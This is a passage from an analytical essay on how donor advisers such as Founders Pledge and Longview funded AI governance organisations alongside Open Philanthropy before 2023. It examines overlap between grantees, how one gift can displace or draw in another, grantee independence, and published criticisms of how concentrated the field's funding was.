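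The result depends on how much of the field Open Philanthropy already funded. If it had funded only three of the ten, drawing from the hat would produce two shared grantees less than 7% of the time, and the same evidence would raise the estimate to about 94%. AI governance before 2023 was much closer to the first case.

The advisers and Open Philanthropy looked for similar things: a large problem, few other funders, capable leaders, and a chance of a success big enough to make up for many failures. Funders who apply the same criteria to the same short list will tend to agree even if they never speak. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders also chose CHAI and GovAI, using a different method and a different donor's money. This modestly supports the view that the two groups were the strong candidates, though the support would be stronger if the recommenders had come from outside the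 same circle.

An adviser who avoided overlap by considering only organisations without Open Philanthropy's support might find some that were new or overlooked, and others that Open Philanthropy had examined and turned down for good reasons. The adviser would need enough expertise to tell them apart. Gleave often hesitated to fund doctoral degrees for a similar reason. He explained that strong candidates can usually find money elsewhere, so the applicants who reach a small fund are disproportionately those whom others have rejected.

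Funders also talk to each other and sometimes agree to support the same grantee. In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund granted up to $200,000 to a new AI safety group under David Krueger at Cambridge. The fund's managers expected the Survival and Flourishing Fund to want to support him too and thought it fair to split the cost, so they arranged to get back the first $120,000 of any grant he received from it. An outsider who saw only that both had funded Krueger might wrongly suspect that one had copied the other.

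An adviser's stated reasons, the order in which funders arrived, and what the adviser turned down are better evidence of copying. Founders Pledge put Open Philanthropy's recommendation at the top of its case for both CHAI and CSET, and its grantee list adds very little to that evidence. Longview's choice of CHAI in December 2022 is harder to interpret. Open Philanthropy, Tallinn, EA Funds and Founders Pledge's members had all supported CHAI by then, and Longview gave its own reasons. The choice would look the same whether Longview's staff had checked Open Philanthropy's opinion carefully or simply accepted it.

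## Whether the advisers' money was additional to Open Philanthropy's

Most of the AI organisations that Founders Pledge and Longview recommended before 2023 already had grants from Open Philanthropy. If Open Philanthropy gave those organisations less because the advisers' donors gave more, the organisations gained less than the donors gave, and the donors in effect paid partly for whatever Open Philanthropy funded instead.

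### How one gift can displace another

Funders call this effect funging, from "fungible". Suppose a donor gives a sum g to a think tank, and the think tank's main funder responds by cutting its own grant by a fraction f of that sum. The think tank gains (1 − f)g, and the main funder has fg to spend elsewhere. If a founder gives $1 million, the results for three values of f are:

| f | Think tank gains | Main funder can spend elsewhere |
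|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| 0.7 | $300,000 | $700,000 |
| 1 | $0 | $1,000,000 |

The think tank would record a $1 million gift in every case, so f can't be worked out from lists of grants. Measuring it requires knowing what the main funder would have given if the founder had not donated, and nobody seems to have done this for AI governance. Open Philanthropy was in the best position to try, because its staff knew what they had planned to grant. But even in its review of 2024, it wrote that it had no "clear principles" yet for handling fungibility among its own partner donors, beyond being upfront with them about the risks.

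Giving What We Can tells donors to Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund (the later name of the Longtermism Fund) that in many cases major funders will give less to the organisations the fund supports. So f is often above zero, though Giving What We Can doesn't estimate it. The statement is fairly credible because Giving What We Can helped to create the fund and recommends it, and telling donors this might put some of them off.

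Whether a gift was additional probably depends a great deal on its size. Longview's grant to CHAI in December 2022 was less than 1% of what Open Philanthropy had already given the centre. Open Philanthropy is very unlikely to have changed a grant of several million dollars because of it, and its staff probably never noticed the small gift that conference guests sent to CSET. Gifts of this size were therefore probably additional, but they made little difference to organisations with so much money. A private client's gift of $1 million would have been more noticeable, and so more likely to displace other money.

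The donor might also have given without any advice. If half of a $1 million gift was due to the adviser and f was 0.7, the adviser added $150,000 to the grantee's budget (half of $300,000), though the adviser's annual report would still count $1 million.

Under Ben Delo's planned partnership with Open Philanthropy, its staff were to allocate his money. The partnership would therefore have had the same effect as a gift with f equal to 1, and no particular grantee would have gained from Delo choosing it.

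### When an outside gift brings in more money

The opposite happens when the main funder limits its share of a budget. Suppose it will pay for at most half of a think tank's budget, and the think tank could use $4 million but has raised only $1 million from others. The main funder gives $1 million. If a founder then gives another $1 million, the main funder can raise its grant to $2 million, and the budget doubles from $2 million to $4 million.

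In the formula, f is −1. The think tank gains twice what the founder gave, and the main funder has $1 million less for everything else. If the main funder will provide at most a share s of the think tank's budget, each outside dollar lets it give another s/(1 − s) dollars, or 25 cents at 20%, a dollar at half and two dollars at two thirds. Once the think tank has all the money it can use, any further gift displaces the main funder's money as before.

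Open Philanthropy had a soft limit on its share of an organisation's funding. In March 2017 it wrote that it typically avoided providing more than half, because the organisation would become fragile. Sometimes it matched all the other donors combined. Karnofsky later said in an interview that the limit had only ever been a "nervousness thing", and that Open Philanthropy supplied more than half of the money of many effective altruist organisations, and sometimes 95%. He thought outside gifts did add some money, but less than a dollar for each dollar given.

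Karnofsky also described a "fair share" calculation, in which staff estimated how much money in the field could go to an organisation and Open Philanthropy paid its share, often about two thirds. If a think tank needed $3 million, Open Philanthropy might grant $2 million and leave the rest to others.

A founder who gave the missing $1 million would add all of it, provided that Open Philanthropy would otherwise have left the gap open. If it would have given in after six months, the founder saved it $1 million and the think tank gained only some time. Open Philanthropy's dominance of CHAI's funding looks more like the work of a funder that filled gaps when nobody else came forward. (Its staff warned individual donors that they often recommended filling a gap completely.)

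Grantees can set limits too. GiveWell, from which Open Philanthropy grew, decided in 2013 to ask Good Ventures for no more than 20% of its operating budget. Two years later GiveWell (2015) kept that limit for its work on top charities but raised it to 50% for the Open Philanthropy Project, which by then accounted for about half of GiveWell's expenses. So a grantee may raise its limit when the old one becomes inconvenient, and outside donations then bring in less additional money from the main funder than the donors expected.

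Such limits now seem to be common in AI work. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) reports that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their funding to come from a single source like Good Ventures. A dollar from another donor can therefore let a grantee accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures, and Coefficient Giving has occasionally offered formal matches at that rate. In August 2023, Open Philanthropy offered two of the EA Funds, including the Long-Term Future Fund, $2 for every $1 that others gave over six months. It capped its own contribution at $3.5 million per fund.

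All these examples date from after 2022, and none involves a gift that Founders Pledge or Longview recommended. Also, a match adds money only if the funder would otherwise have kept it. There is no known case before 2023 of gifts from an adviser's donors leading Open Philanthropy to give more to an AI organisation.

### What the displaced money is worth to the donor

Giving What We Can thinks it is good that major funders such as Open Philanthropy can move money they save on one grantee to other longtermist projects, but warns that donors with different values may disagree. It suggests that these donors look through Open Philanthropy's grants and decide.

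The founder in the example can calculate what her gift is worth to her. She values a dollar at her think tank at 1, and a dollar that the main funder spends elsewhere at v. With f at 0.7, her $1 million is worth $300,000 plus $700,000 times v. If she trusts the main funder's judgement, v might be 0.9, and her gift is worth $930,000. If she cares only about her own country's AI laws, v is zero, and her gift is worth $300,000. If she thinks the main funder's next grant would do harm, v might be −0.5, and her gift is worth −$50,000, so she should have kept her money.

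A founder like the last one could realistically exist in AI governance, because informed people disagree about whether some goals, such as early regulation, are good or bad. Founders Pledge's members were probably more exposed to this problem than Longview's clients, because they had pledged money to charity in general, while Longview's early clients had usually accepted longtermism before they gave to AI. Founders Pledge warned its members that other donors might fill CSET's funding gap, but it didn't explain in the write-up that members' gifts might in effect support Open Philanthropy's other grants.

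Even a donor who agreed with Open Philanthropy had a reason to hesitate before 2023. Karnofsky (2018) explained that reaching other donors was not yet a major priority, because Open Philanthropy first needed more good recommendations than Moskovitz and Tuna could fund. A dollar that another donor saved Open Philanthropy in 2018 would therefore probably have stayed in Good Ventures' account for years. It might still have done some good later, when Open Philanthropy had found more to fund in AI, but Open Philanthropy was not short of money at the time.

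Coefficient Giving now argues the reverse, that other donors' money is unusually valuable. It believes it can typically recommend AI grants to them that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. But if Good Ventures cut its own grant by 70% of the gift, then under the formula a donated dollar would be worth $1.30 to $2.20 of Good Ventures' marginal spending, since 30 cents would add to the recommended project's funding. A donated dollar would achieve the full multiple only if it funded a grant that Good Ventures wouldn't have made, or if matching drew in more of its money.

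Some grants meet that condition. Coefficient Giving mentions conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy but may not suit Good Ventures. It also uses the essay to recruit donors who can give at least $250,000 a year, and its staff already advise more than 20 individuals who give significant amounts to AI safety. The figure of two to five times is its own estimate, published without a calculation.

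### Speed and a grantee's independence

A second donor can matter even if the grantee's total stays the same. The best example from the two advisers came after 2022. The EU's AI Act provides for a Code of Practice that describes how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties, and civil society groups were invited to help draft it. In 2024 Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund gave six of these groups $733,000 in emergency support. This was about 57% of the fund's grantmaking that year, according to Longview's summary on the EA Forum.

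Longview gave three reasons for using its public fund: many donors could understand the case, the fund could pay quickly, and the groups needed several sources of money to "remain credibly independent from any single interest group". Speed matters because a group that can't pay a lawyer until the drafting is over has missed its chance, however large the eventual grant. If Longview paid at once and a larger funder later gave that much less, the group would receive the same total but have some of it in time.

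The argument about independence concerns how other people see the grantee. Coefficient Giving also makes this argument, and holds that money is less interchangeable in policy than in, for example, delivering services. A right-of-centre group benefits from funders who are recognisably right of centre, and a group working on European policy benefits from recognisably European ones. Someone at the European Commission who hears the same advice from six organisations will naturally give it less weight after learning that the money for all six came from one American fortune.

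Longview's fund only partly met this need. Many small donors had supplied the money, but Longview alone chose the groups and would have decided whether to support them again. Longview says its operations are funded by donors who believe in its mission, and Open Philanthropy was one of them. A company lobbyist who wanted to discredit the six groups could easily have traced that connection.

The six groups also had another possible source of money. The European AI & Society Fund's *New grantees start work to put social justice at the heart* announces grants for work on implementing the AI Act, including about €45,500 for BEUC, a European consumer organisation. The fund's outlook and donors are closer to European civil society than Longview's. Longview was therefore not the only funder to see the need, though it may have paid sooner or supported groups that the other fund had passed over.

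Founders Pledge might have done something similar years earlier. Such groups lacked recognisably European donors, and Founders Pledge had members in Europe who could have been those donors. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. But both AI organisations on Founders Pledge's main list were American.

Donors also differ in what they are willing to be associated with. Moskovitz has written that he hopes a more diverse group will fund everything he supports, to spread "their dollar and non-dollar costs". By non-dollar costs he means mainly damage to reputation. His example is research on whether digital minds matter morally, which he thinks makes people misread concerns about AI safety as a fear of conscious machines. Good Ventures has decided not to support that field, so another donor's money there would not displace any of its funding.

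The same decision shows the risk of relying on one funder. When Good Ventures stopped funding some areas, it said it hoped other donors would step in and that this would lead to "more diversified bases of funding". *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, a post that asked for news a few months later, names one group that had found a replacement, Wild Animal Initiative, whose funding gap the Navigation Fund agreed to fill through 2026. The post says few others had been in touch. A second supporter is useful to a grantee that loses its main funder, even if that supporter's gifts add nothing to the grantee's budget in ordinary years. Good Ventures didn't leave AI governance before 2023, so the advisers' grantees never needed this protection.

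### A check on one funder's mistakes

Coefficient Giving also gives its own limits as a reason for more funders. It describes its and Good Ventures' share of philanthropic money for AI safety as "concentrated", and expects that other donors could correct its blind spots. It has at times wished that others had made different bets.

Its example is technical safety research. Open Philanthropy committed about $50 million to such projects in 2024 and later concluded that it had moved too slowly. According to its review of that year, it had struggled to hire senior staff, been disappointed by its earlier grants in the area, and failed to notice quickly enough that better AI models were making safety research more productive. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, was already supporting some of this work, and Coefficient Giving is glad that it was. The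 review lists a second gap in AI information security, such as preventing the theft of models, where nobody at Open Philanthropy had clear responsibility for several years.

Coefficient Giving also names Longview, whose staff it helps pay, as an independent adviser it welcomes. It doesn't mention any grant where Longview acted first, and its example is about technical research in 2024, so this is weak evidence of what the advisers did in AI governance before 2023.

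A second funder fills more of the gaps left by the first if it chooses independently. Suppose Open Philanthropy overlooks 30% of the good organisations in a field. If a second funder also overlooks 30%, but makes its mistakes independently, both will miss only 9% of them. If the second funder takes its list from the first, together they will still miss 30%. Founders Pledge was close to taking its list from Open Philanthropy when it recommended CHAI and CSET, and closer to choosing independently when it helped to start the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab.

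More funders can also mean more bad grants. If each of two independent funders has a 10% chance of supporting a project that will do harm, the chance that at least one does is 19%. This risk matters in a field where a badly timed campaign can bring on the wrong regulation, and a donor adviser with little expertise would add to it. Advisers therefore have a reason to talk to Open Philanthropy before funding a project that its staff know about, but they should ask for its reasons as well as its verdict.

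### The critics

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) is the best-known academic criticism of the field's narrowness. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp worked at institutes that study existential risk, she at Oxford and he at Cambridge. They argued that a "techno-utopian approach" dominated the field. This approach combines longtermism with the beliefs that we should maximise total well-being and that enhanced "posthuman" lives could be better than ours. They wrote that few people hold all three views, so it is risky to base the study of dangers to everyone on them.

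Most of the evidence on money in Cremer and Kemp's paper is in a footnote. By 1 December 2021, Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for potential risks from AI and over $14 million to the Future of Humanity Institute, where Cremer worked. Cremer and Kemp wrote that the techno-utopian approach "appears to resonate with key funders" and gave Karnofsky's writing as an example. This shows that funders and researchers agreed, but not that the funders caused the agreement, since people who already held these views might have founded both the institutes and the foundations.

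The two researchers gave more direct evidence when they announced the paper. They wrote that some senior colleagues had tried to stop them from publishing it, largely for fear of offending funders such as Open Philanthropy. They didn't know whether the fear was justified, but it could affect what researchers write even if Open Philanthropy never punished anybody.

In January 2023, soon after FTX collapsed, about ten anonymous members of the effective altruism movement published a longer attack. They described Open Philanthropy's role in many areas of existential risk as "almost hegemonic" and recommended a larger number and variety of funders. Two of their points apply directly to donor advisers.

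The first is about delegation. The critics welcomed the FTX Future Fund's use of regrantors, but objected that the fund had picked them itself, that they mostly shared its outlook, and that it still had to approve their choices. By this argument, giving money to an adviser from the same circle, as the fund did with Longview, spreads the work of choosing grants but adds little new judgement.

The critics also worried that the movement depended on a few fortunes in technology and cryptocurrency, two closely connected industries. The donors the advisers recruited did little to reduce that dependence. Founders Pledge's members are mostly technology entrepreneurs, and Delo and Sam Bankman-Fried made their money in cryptocurrency. A crash in technology shares could shrink Good Ventures' wealth and the members' pledges at the same time. The critics named Delo, alongside Bankman-Fried, as a morally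 questionable billionaire whom the movement had courted. New donors bring their own risks to a grantee's reputation, which an adviser also has to weigh when introducing them.

Karnofsky replied to the anonymous critics that Open Philanthropy tries to judge applicants by their record and their proposals, and that it was much more likely to refuse them for a poor fit with its goals than for disagreement. He did not find it surprising that people moved between Open Philanthropy and its grantees, since it funded a large share of the organisations working on its main issues. He denied that these causes were a billionaires' hobby, because Moskovitz and Tuna had been reluctant to work on existential risks before coming round to it. He largely agreed with the critics about the concentration of funding. He thought that spreading the same amount of money among more funders would reduce some of the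 problems, but he had seen no promising way to do it.

In another reply, a commenter objected to Cremer and Kemp's wish for more democratic decisions. If a citizens' assembly or any form of consensus allocated the money, the commenter argued, hits-based giving would become impossible, and so would finding neglected causes, because by definition most people don't yet care about those. This is a good argument against voting on grants, but not against having more funders, each of whom can back an unpopular idea.

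Donor advisers could have supplied those funders without any vote, although the people deciding would still have been rich. In his interview, Karnofsky said that a grantee with only one funder worries about what will happen if it ever annoys that funder, and that this makes the relationship unhealthy. An adviser removes that worry only if it would keep recommending a grantee that had fallen out with Open Philanthropy. Given how Founders Pledge had argued for CHAI and CSET, its case for either centre would probably have been much weaker if Open Philanthropy had withdrawn its support.
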